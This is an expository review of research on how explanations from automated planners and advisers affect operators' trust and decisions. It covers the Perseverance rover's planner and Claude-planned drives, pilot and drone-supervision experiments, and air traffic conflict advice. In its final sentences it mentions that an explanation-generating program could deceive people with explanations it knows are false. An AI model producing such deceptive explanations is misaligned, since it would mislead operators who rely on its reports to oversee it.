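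When something unexpected happens on Mars, engineers can find out afterwards why the scheduler made its decisions. The rover can't transmit enough data to send a record of every scheduling step, so it sends a summary of the schedule, with the conditions at the start and end. On Earth, a program called test_gen reruns the rover's scheduling code from the same starting conditions and records each step. This record accurately explains a decision made in flight, provided that the summary contains everything the scheduler used.

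### Handing over control in stages

JPL first let the planner control the rover in three trials between May and July 2023. In the first, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio sessions, heating and sleep. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering work for a whole Martian day. Operators then practiced for two weeks in August with a nearly identical rover on Earth.

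The version introduced in October could shift activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. At first, JPL also added constraints to every plan that limited how far activities could move and how many could run at once. Connell and colleagues say this took extra development work but was worth it, partly because it helped build trust. The constraints also reduced how much time and energy the planner could save. Removing them became the top strategic priority after the planner entered service. A second version could reorder activities and add optional ones when there was energy to spare.

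More than 150 staff attended a "Flight School" with seven sessions and over ten hours of material. For about six months, operators had a specialist in the room who understood the planner's behavior. JPL told scientists that the planner would adjust the times of their activities, but that the scientists would still decide what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

### The planner's record

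By December 2025, the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols, Chien reports. In that time, Perseverance carried out over 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested, drove more than 20 kilometers and collected more than ten rock cores.

These totals measure how much JPL relied on the planner, not how much it improved the mission. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the software raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities. He thinks the greater benefit is that the rover now needs fewer days just to recharge.

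The planner can also improve the quality of a measurement. The SHERLOC instrument works best within a narrow temperature range, but operators used to allow so much time for heating that it was often too warm. The planner can start heating later if the rover is warmer than expected, and can begin the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

Other results were less impressive. Parjan and Gaines report that about 20% of the energy saved in the first months was wasted because the battery was already near its limit. Waldram reports that daily planning on Earth took 6.5 hours on average in early 2025, against a goal of five.

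Most of these figures come from people who built or run the planner, and no second rover used the old system at the same time for comparison. But the basic saving is easy to explain, because the planner can use time and energy that a fixed schedule would have wasted.

### What explanation and testing each contributed

Waldram, who leads the project, writes that trust "was established" once operators had become used to working with constraints, the developers of the tools on Earth had checked that their model handled those constraints properly, and the mission had gained time and energy. Crosscheck probably helped operators get used to the constraints. An operator who sees why an activity failed also learns how the scheduler treats constraints, and can write a better plan the next day. Explanation could therefore improve the plans as well as the operators' attitude to the software.

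Crosscheck could do much less to support trust in the decisions the planner makes on Mars. Nobody reads a rationale before the rover acts on a revised schedule, and conditions there may differ from the forecast that Crosscheck explained. Operators who let the planner make these decisions relied on the tests and, later, on its record.

But the tests also depended on people who understood the scheduler. Engineers had to predict what it should do in each case, then search the results for behavior they could not explain. They could have run 182 tests on a black-box model, whose workings people cannot follow, but they would probably have found it harder to choose the cases, find the causes of the failures and fix them. For the same reason, test_gen may have helped JPL keep using the planner after anomalies, though none of the team's accounts measures its effect.

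The training, the gradual release and the specialist in the room could also explain much of the trust, and JPL introduced them all within a few months. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust was often harder than developing the software. To isolate Crosscheck's contribution, JPL would have had to give it to only some operators, then compare the two groups' plans.

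The planner's uninterrupted use is weak evidence of what individual operators thought of it, because the mission made it the standard system and operators did not choose each morning whether to use it. Waldram gives no questionnaire results, so his statement about trust is the judgment of a project leader who watched the change happen.

### Drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL used routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for two of Perseverance's drives. Engineers cannot replay Claude's reasoning in the same way. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

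A rover's route consists of waypoints, fixed locations where it starts following new instructions. Human drivers normally choose them using images and terrain data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers gave Claude information from years of driving the rover. Claude analyzed orbital images, joined ten-meter segments into a path, and critiqued and revised its route. It then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

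Engineers checked the commands in a simulation that models more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's position along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes before sending it to Mars. One change was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, that showed the ripples more clearly.

Anthropic and JPL do not describe engineers using any reasons from Claude to decide whether the route was safe. The engineers did not need reasons to compare the waypoints with the images or to simulate the drive. Claude's reasons might not have revealed the problem at the ripples, because Claude lacked the images that showed the ripples clearly. The drivers corrected the route because they had those images.

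The rover's navigation software also protected it during the drive. The software can steer around obstacles between waypoints and stay out of zones that human drivers have marked as forbidden. JPL already had long experience with it. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance had done over 90% of its driving autonomously by December 2025.

A visualization tool called Caspian helps Perseverance's drivers understand why the navigation software chose one path over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the December 10 drive, with black lines for the paths the software considered from moment to moment. Caspian does not explain why Claude put a waypoint in a particular place.

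Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would choose a bad route. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. How much time they save overall will depend on how much checking they continue to do. If they reviewed routes less closely, they would be more likely to miss a problem like the one at the ripples, which they found by looking at the terrain themselves.

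## Pilots and drone operators shown or denied the system's rationale

Experiments can isolate the effect of explanations, unlike JPL's experience with Perseverance. Researchers give people advice from the same software and vary how much of its rationale appears on the screen. Several experiments tested airline pilots or people supervising simulated drones and robots.

### Three displays for an emergency landing

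NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends a runway and a route to pilots who cannot land where they intended or whose aircraft is damaged. For each option, it estimates the risks of the flight there, the approach and the landing from factors such as weather, terrain, crosswind and runway length. In an early simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. Those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash. Because the display had not made the risks clear, researchers from NASA and the US Air Force, including Joseph Lyons, tested displays that explained them more clearly.

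In the first experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), twelve commercial airline pilots each used three displays, with two scenarios per display. The control display listed possible landing sites in random order, each with its weather report, runway details, airport facilities and a map of the route. The value display added the software's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%. The logic display also gave a rating and a short reason for each stage of the flight. For example, it might rate a runway unacceptable because the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing. The researchers derived these reasons from the risks the software had calculated, so the reasons reflected its actual assessment. The pilots worked from slides and had no time limit.

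After using each display, the pilots rated their trust on a questionnaire. Trust was lowest with the control display and highest with the logic display, a statistically significant difference. The value display scored in between and did not differ significantly from either. Ho and colleagues plot the average scores but do not give the numbers.

This result is weaker evidence that reasons help than it first appears, because the control display hid the software's normal ranking of its recommendations. The logic display therefore showed pilots both what the software recommended and why. Comparing the logic display with the value display better isolates the effect of the written reasons, and in that comparison the pilots' trust did not clearly rise.

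In three of the six scenarios, the pilots also knew something important that the software did not take into account. In one, a passenger needed medical care, but the software ignored the medical facilities near each airport. A good operator should follow the software's ranking less closely in such cases. Ho and colleagues measured how well each pilot's ranking of the landing sites matched the software's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship:

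| | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and software had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilots had extra information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the pilots had extra information, they agreed with the software most if they saw its reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that this display may have been "too convincing". But the differences between displays were not statistically significant, and with only 12 pilots, such differences could easily be due to chance or to the choice of scenarios.

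### The same software under time pressure

The second experiment had a more realistic setting. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to play a ground operator who supports aircraft with reduced crews. In each scenario, the pilots had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. Every display showed a new version of the landing software's recommended site for each aircraft, and the pilots could always look up the underlying data. The displays differed only in whether they showed the probability of success and the written reasons.

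The pilots' trust again rose as the display gave more of the rationale, and they checked less. With the basic display, they consulted the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time. When it showed the probability, or the probability and reasons, they did so 28% to 44% of the time.

When the software had found a low-risk landing site, pilots with the basic display looked at alternatives 74% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the probability and 37% for those who also saw written reasons. When even the best site was risky, pilots looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time with every display. The probability seems to have helped them decide which aircraft needed more attention, rather than simply making them careless. Adding the written reasons made no measurable difference to how much they checked.

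The paper's abstract reports that pilots accepted more recommendations when they saw more of the rationale, but its results section reports no statistically significant effect. Acceptance was already high, between 73% and 95%. The software also always recommended the best available site by its own risk estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether the pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

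In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested improving the software's decisions with a method almost identical to the one it already used. He had read the reasons for individual recommendations but had not learned how the software worked in general.

### Goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes

Many researchers who study military robots and drones design their displays with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces it to a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. They notice what is around them, work out what it means and predict what will happen next. The SAT model applies these steps to what an operator needs to know about an automated system:

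1. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
3. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the predictions are.

Suppose software is guiding a convoy. At level 1, the operator learns that the software recommends a different road. At level 2, she learns that the reason is fog on the current one. At level 3, she learns when the convoy should arrive by the new road and how uncertain that estimate is.

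In the second landing experiment, the written reasons were level 2 information and the probability of success was level 3. Chen and colleagues had suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only levels 1 and 3. The pilots' checking fits that suggestion, since the probability changed how much they checked but the reasons did not.

Bhaskara reviews five early tests of displays that gave operators increasing amounts of information about the system's decisions. In the most encouraging test, by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed uncrewed vehicles and chose between the software's preferred plan and an alternative. When the display added the software's reasoning, correct recommendations were accepted more often (up from about 76% to 87%), and wrong ones were rejected more often (up from about 55% to 67%). Also showing what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's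 speed, raised correct rejections to 81%. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload.

The operators relied on the software more appropriately. However, seeing its reasoning alone did not significantly increase their trust in its recommendations, while seeing both its reasoning and its uncertainty did.

Other experiments had different results on which information raises trust. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Trust rose during the session only in the second group. The groups answered questions about what the robot was doing and why about equally well.

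In a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same kind of robot, people trusted the robot more when the display showed its reasoning and the outcomes it predicted than when they saw only the basic display. When the display also included uncertainty, trust was no longer significantly higher than with the basic display. Showing uncertainty may therefore have helped trust in one task and hurt it in another. Bhaskara concludes that the five tests do not establish how much information operators should get, or which kind.

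### Extra detail and complacency

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) tested whether giving operators reasons prevents complacency, meaning accepting advice without checking it enough. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago it was reported, such as one hour.

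In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the age of the report undid this benefit. Wright attributes the reversal to ambiguity, since participants could not tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate. They tended to accept the recommendation rather than become more cautious.

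Bhaskara reports that in this convoy task, people who saw only the reason trusted the program least, even though they made the fewest wrong acceptances. People who also saw the report's age trusted the program most.

In Wright's second experiment, participants had information about both routes. They rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations whether or not they saw reasons. The reasons did not increase trust and had little effect on complacency, although the age of the report again seemed to encourage it.

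A larger experiment tested whether people use a detailed rationale to catch mistakes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. In each one, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The program was right 75% of the time, and the students had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

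In half of the missions, the students also saw how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores. When the program was wrong, the mistake was visible in the calculation. For example, if the program had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from that vehicle's chart, and a student could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

With this display, the students accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster, and reported more trust and less workload. They became better overall at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected wrong recommendations no more often than before, even though the screen showed the information they needed to identify the errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2021 experiment in which people who saw more of the rationale became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

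About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant that it was right 90% or 60% of the time. They rejected more recommendations when its confidence was low, both correct and wrong ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Mercado's uncertainty notes may have worked better because people could see from them what was uncertain. Someone who reads that fog might slow a vehicle can consider whether that would change the best plan, whereas a "somewhat" confident rating gives them nothing specific to check. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of note.

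### Listing the options and explaining failures

A system can also provide a rationale by showing the options it rejected. Luo, Du and Yang (2020), in *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, tested this with a computer game in which players search a grid of squares for gold. A player loses 100 points for falling into a pit and 1,000 for meeting a monster, and gains 500 for finding the gold. An assistant recommends the next square.

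In one condition, players saw only the recommendation. In the other, they saw every square they could move to next, with the probability of each outcome and the expected score. If a square might hold a pit but not the monster, the assistant treated a pit, the gold and an empty square as equally likely, so the expected score was (−100 + 500 + 0) / 3, or about 133 points. If a square might hold the monster but not a pit, the expected score was (−1,000 + 500 + 0) / 3, or about −167. Players who saw both scores could tell why the assistant preferred the first square and by how much.

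Luo and colleagues recruited 34 people and analyzed data from 28, excluding the rest because of technical faults or unusual scores. Each person played five maps with the list of options and five with only the recommendation. Their trust grew from map to map with the list, but did not change significantly without it. In a statistical model of the results, the list increased trust, higher trust led players to accept more recommendations, and accepting more recommendations raised their scores.

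The last step depended on how good the assistant was. Playing alone, it earned on average 91% of the score available to a player who could see the whole map. People can improve their scores by accepting advice from an assistant this good without reading its reasons. Luo and colleagues note that the display still needs testing with a less capable assistant.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that telling people why an automated aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. People usually become more wary of an aid after seeing it fail, but an explanation can make the failure seem like an understandable exception. This helps if the aid is otherwise reliable, but if it is not, the explanation leads people to discount a useful warning.

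The effect of an explanation can also wear off. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play a video game while watching a small robot cross a map, and to press a button if it entered certain squares. Half of them also learned beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. The researchers took steady play as a sign that someone was relying on the robot instead of watching it.

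In the first two trials, people who had received the explanation kept more of their attention on the game. By the third trial, the explanation made no significant difference, probably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. The questionnaires did not detect these changes in attention. An explanation may be most useful to someone who is new to a system, although in the treasure game the benefit grew with practice. This could be because the list of options gave players new information at every move, whereas the robot's explanation was a single sentence heard before each trial, but nobody has tested this.

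### Why this rather than that?

A full rationale can be long, and much of it may be irrelevant to the operator's question. A contrastive explanation can be shorter. A scientist might want one when a rover plan leaves out her observation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a program can produce one. A BDI ("belief, desire, intention") agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing among plans based on its beliefs about the world. Its goals and plans form a tree, with the main goal at the top and individual actions at the bottom.

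In Winikoff's example, the main goal is to get coffee. The agent can use the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, or a machine in the office of a colleague called Ann, or it can pay at a shop. It chooses the kitchen and picks up its own card. If the user asks why it did that, the full explanation contains six reasons:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
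- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two reasons remain, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use it. The method finds the point in the tree where the two actions diverge and drops reasons for earlier choices, such as Ann's absence, because they don't help explain the choice of card. The short answer is as faithful as the long one, since both come from the tree that the agent follows. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, these contrastive explanations stayed about the same length on average while the full ones grew beyond ten reasons.

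Winikoff then tested full and contrastive explanations on members of the public, analyzing answers from 104 people. They read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. When he later showed everyone both versions, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

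In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn, which readers may have wanted to know. Winikoff suggests that people may dislike a contrastive explanation if it compares the action with an alternative they had not considered. Letting users name the alternative would avoid this.

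People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. Their median scores on a five-point scale were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But the group that received no explanation did not differ significantly from either group, scoring 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust. His participants only read about the systems and did not have to accept or reject any advice, so the results do not show which kind of explanation leads to better decisions.

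### Asking questions about drone alerts

A chatbot could let operators choose which part of a rationale to read. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested one with software that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The software uses a black-box model trained on network traffic and flight data. Separate programs explain each alert after the model raises it. They score how much each input contributed, find changes that would have led to a different verdict, and let the operator alter an input to see what happens.

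To check whether the contribution scores were faithful, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring inputs with values drawn from other records. They then measured how far the model's probability for its original verdict fell:

Δ<sub>k</sub> = p(original inputs) − average p(top k inputs replaced)

They averaged this drop over k = 1 to 5. If the scores identify inputs the model used, replacing those inputs should sharply lower the probability. This test covers the scores but not a chatbot's descriptions of them.

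The researchers recruited 57 people with experience in AI or machine learning, but did not require experience with drones. One group saw only the software's classifications. A second group could also look up explanations on a dashboard of charts. A third could ask a language model, which ran the same explanation tools and summarized their results. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, giving an answer before and after using the display. The software had classified 14 of the alerts correctly and six incorrectly.

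| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong first answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of display improved accuracy, mainly because people agreed more often with software that was usually right. Accepting every verdict would have given 70% accuracy, and the chatbot group did barely better. They almost always gave up a correct answer when the software contradicted it. They rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally (4.23 against 4.20).

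Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent summaries made it easier for people to accept the advice without looking at the evidence. This is plausible, since both displays drew on the same explanation tools. But they report statistical tests across all three groups, not between the dashboard and the chatbot, and each group had only about 19 people. They also did not test whether people would reject more wrong verdicts if the chatbot made them examine the evidence first.

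### Workload, ambiguity and checking

Pilots in both landing experiments trusted the software most when they saw its reasons, although only the second experiment put them under time pressure, so workload does not explain why reasons increased trust in some experiments and not in others. Workload may have more effect on how operators use the reasons. A pilot with six aircraft to land has to decide which recommendations to check, and a probability may be quicker to use than a written argument. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the workload while keeping the display the same.

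There is better evidence that ambiguous details can do harm. Wright randomly assigned people to displays with or without one detail, the age of the report, and adding it made their decisions worse. She attributes this to the detail's ambiguity, but the detail may also have made the recommendation look better supported.

Reasons might help most when they give operators information they could not otherwise get. This would fit the difference between Wright's two experiments. A report of fog was more useful to people who knew little about the alternative route than to people who could compare both routes themselves. But this compares separate experiments, and people in the second experiment also had more to read.

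Being able to check advice doesn't help people who don't check it. The students in the 2024 experiment could have found the program's mistakes by checking its calculations, but they had 25 seconds per mission and the program was usually right. Many may have decided checking every calculation was not worth the effort. Researchers could test this by giving people more time or making the program wrong more often.

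Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Professionals know more about the task and may have firmer preferences, such as air traffic controllers' preference for their own solutions. The airline pilots often judged a landing site by whether they felt able to land there, and they tended to rate the options as safer than the software did. They had strong grounds to disagree with the software only in the three scenarios where it lacked information, and the results there were too uncertain to show whether its rationale had misled them.

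## Air traffic controllers and automated conflict advice

En-route air traffic controllers direct aircraft cruising between airports. They try to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft come within five nautical miles (about nine kilometers) of each other horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. Software can detect a conflict minutes ahead and propose a solution, such as a turn or a climb for one aircraft. The controller then has seconds to accept the solution or reject it and find her own.

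Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and controllers differ in which they prefer. The researchers Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn think these preferences partly explain why controllers reject automated advice. In their view, an operator can struggle with a system because its reasoning differs from hers, as well as because that reasoning is hidden. An explanation reveals the reasoning but doesn't remove the difference. The researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely an aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's. If controllers mainly want advice that matches their own approach, they may need few explanations from a tool that provides it.

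### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Earlier developers had tried to build tools that solve conflicts as people do, but could not guarantee that the tools would match any particular controller. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using no solving software. The researchers recorded controllers' solutions and later replayed them as if a machine had produced them.

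Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control center in Ireland took part. In the first session, they solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. The researchers had made four versions of each basic scenario by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft leave the area, so each controller solved the same conflict four times without knowing it.

About two weeks later, the controllers repeated the scenarios, this time with an "automation advisory" to which they had 15 seconds to respond. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half repeated a colleague's solution, which was also safe but differed in which aircraft it moved, whether it changed heading or speed, or which way the aircraft turned. The simulator kept every aircraft at one altitude, so controllers could not solve a conflict by changing an aircraft's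 altitude.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', a statistically significant difference. They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster (4.9 seconds against 5.9). Afterwards, they said they had not recognized the replays.

None of the advisories came with reasons, so explanations cannot account for this difference, and the experiment cannot show whether matching works better than explaining. It also shows little about the quality of decisions, because every advisory was safe and a controller who accepted all of them would have kept the aircraft apart.

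The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. Controllers might also scrutinize a familiar-looking solution less, which would be dangerous if it were wrong, but the experiment included no wrong advice.

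### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a follow-up study with 14 controllers in Sweden. They considered whether controllers solve conflicts inconsistently, whether controllers are biased against machines or against outside advice in general, and whether the display made the advice hard to understand.

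Whether controllers were consistent depended on what counted as the same solution. Turning aircraft A to pass behind B leaves the two aircraft in the same arrangement as turning B to pass in front of A. A controller who alternates between these turns is consistent about which aircraft goes first but not about which one she moves. The researchers tried four definitions. By at least one of them, every controller solved a repeated conflict the same way at least three times out of four. The Shannon replays may therefore have copied features of a solution that some controllers did not care about.

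To test for bias, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. These controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

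The other nine participants were trainees, who used two versions of the display. They found the rationale for a solution easier to understand with the more detailed version but accepted advice equally often with both. The more detailed version showed how other aircraft limited the possible turns and speeds, but not why the tool had chosen one solution over another, so the comparison was a weak test of explanation. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching advisories and 12 of 18 non-matching ones. This difference was in the same direction as the Shannon result but was not statistically significant.

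### Varying match and explanation together

The European MAHALO project varied both factors in one experiment. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two participants because of faulty data. Most had much more experience than the Shannon group, which averaged 2.5 years. The controllers in Italy averaged 21 years and those in Sweden 16.5.

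Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn when it found a conflict. They could accept the turn, adjust it or choose something else. The advice was one of three types:

- **Personal** advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- **Group** advice came from a machine-learning model trained on many controllers' solutions.
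- **Optimized** advice ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers also varied the amount of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text describing the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest point.

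Everyone worked on the same two conflicts, A and B. The controllers' ratings of how much they agreed with the advice gave no consistent winner:

| | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimized rated above personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference between types |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimized rated above group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group rated above optimized |

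The personal advice for conflict A may not have matched the Italian controllers' own approaches, which could explain why the result appears to contradict the idea that controllers prefer advice that matches their approach. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the personal advice by hand from six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions. In conflict A, controllers who saw only the recommended heading rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimized advice.

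In the three cases with a clear difference, controllers tended to agree most with the advice that they rated as most like their own. This fits the matching hypothesis, but they gave both ratings at the same time, so liking a solution may have led them to think they would have done the same. The earlier Swedish group rated identical solutions as more like their own when a human had supposedly produced them, which suggests that judgments of similarity can shift in this way.

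More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the measures, though controllers tended to respond slightly less favorably when they saw more. For conflict B in Italy, as the explanations became more detailed, agreement rose for group advice but fell for personal and optimized advice.

The researchers found that the distance controllers like to keep between aircraft might explain this. They split the controllers in each country by whether their usual distance was close to the one the optimized advice aimed for. Controllers whose usual distance was close tended to respond as well or better with more explanation, while the others tended to respond worse. For conflict B in Italy, the optimized advice aimed for 7.7 nautical miles. When the text stated this distance, the median controller in the close group left it unchanged, while the median controller in the other group changed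 it by 2.57 miles.

This comparison is tentative because the researchers could make 84 such comparisons, across seven measures, three levels of explanation and two conflicts in each of two countries. They report 11 statistically significant differences, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favored the controllers who were close to the advised distance.

If the pattern is real, the explanations helped controllers notice when a solution did not suit them and change it, even though acceptance did not rise. Westin and colleagues argue that designers should aim for this kind of informed decision, and that better understanding need not lead to more agreement. They also conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, which fits the results from Sweden better than those from Italy. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU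 summary of the project, reports that controllers were open to using the tool but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

### Correcting the controller's picture of the situation

The MAHALO text described what a solution would achieve. The researchers suggest that future systems should also explain why a solution is better than the one the operator prefers. Such a contrastive explanation is useful only if the tool identifies where its assessment of the situation differs from the operator's.

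Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose a method for explaining a program's plan to a person. They assume that the program and the person each have a model of the problem, which includes the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, what it does and how much it counts against a plan. The program's plan is the best one in its own model but may look poor in the person's. Model reconciliation means finding corrections to the person's model that make the plan look best there too. Every correction has to match the program's model.

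If C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and M′ is the person's model after the corrections, an explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = min<sub>p</sub> C(p, M′).

Once the person has the corrected information, no alternative plan p looks better to them than the program's plan π. The shortest explanation that meets this condition is called a minimally complete explanation.

In an invented example, aircraft A and B are converging at the same altitude. The controller wants to separate them with the least extra distance, and the tool is designed to do the same. The controller believes that turning A right would add 4 nautical miles, turning A left 7, and turning B right 9. She expects the tool to recommend a right turn for A, but it recommends a left turn, which appears to waste 3 nautical miles.

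The tool has three pieces of information she lacks. A block of airspace to the right of A has closed. B will leave the area at a different point than she expects, so turning it right would add only 5 miles. A third aircraft, C, is in the way of that turn.

| What the controller knows | Turn A right | Turn A left | Turn B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original picture | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| The closure | Not possible | 7 | 9 |
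| The closure and B's new exit point | Not possible | 7 | 5 |
| The closure and aircraft C | Not possible | 7 | Not possible |
| All three facts | Not possible | 7 | Not possible |

The tool looks for an explanation by trying single corrections to her original picture, then combinations, until its own plan comes out best. Here one correction is enough, because once she learns that the airspace is closed, turning A left becomes the best option she can see. The tool can leave out the other two facts, which would take time to read and would not change her conclusion. If she knows that the airspace has just reopened, the explanation also shows her that the tool's information is out of date, and she can reject the advice.

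But a short explanation can fail to justify the advice once she learns more. If a colleague mentions B's new exit point, turning B right seems to add only 5 miles, and the advice looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about. Here, that means telling her about both the closure and aircraft C.

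They also describe the opposite approach, in which the program changes its plan to fit the person's expectations and accepts a worse plan as a result. This resembles matching advice to a controller's style. They note that this approach is not always feasible. It is impossible in the example, because the controller expects a right turn into closed airspace and only one of the three turns would work.

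Using the method in a control room would be difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program already has the person's model, while a real tool would have to infer what a controller knows. It might record which airspace notices she has opened, but she could have opened one and forgotten it. Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that people can find the best plan as reliably as the software can.

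Computing time is another obstacle. In tests on block-stacking puzzles, the program took 2 to 19 seconds to find the shortest explanation when the models differed in three ways, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours when they differed in ten. The Shannon controllers had 15 seconds to respond. A tool could prepare some explanations in advance, but they could become outdated as traffic changes.

How much the method shortens an explanation also varied. In problems about a rover, the program needed to correct only one or two of ten differences, but in problems about transporting goods, it needed to correct at least four of five. These tests used generated problems and no human participants. The shortest explanation may not be the most useful to people. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that users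 do not value them equally.

Each correction comes from the program's own model, so the explanations are faithful to that model, but they are selective. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a program could deceive people with explanations that it "knows are not true". The same search would then look for whatever false statement made the plan seem best.

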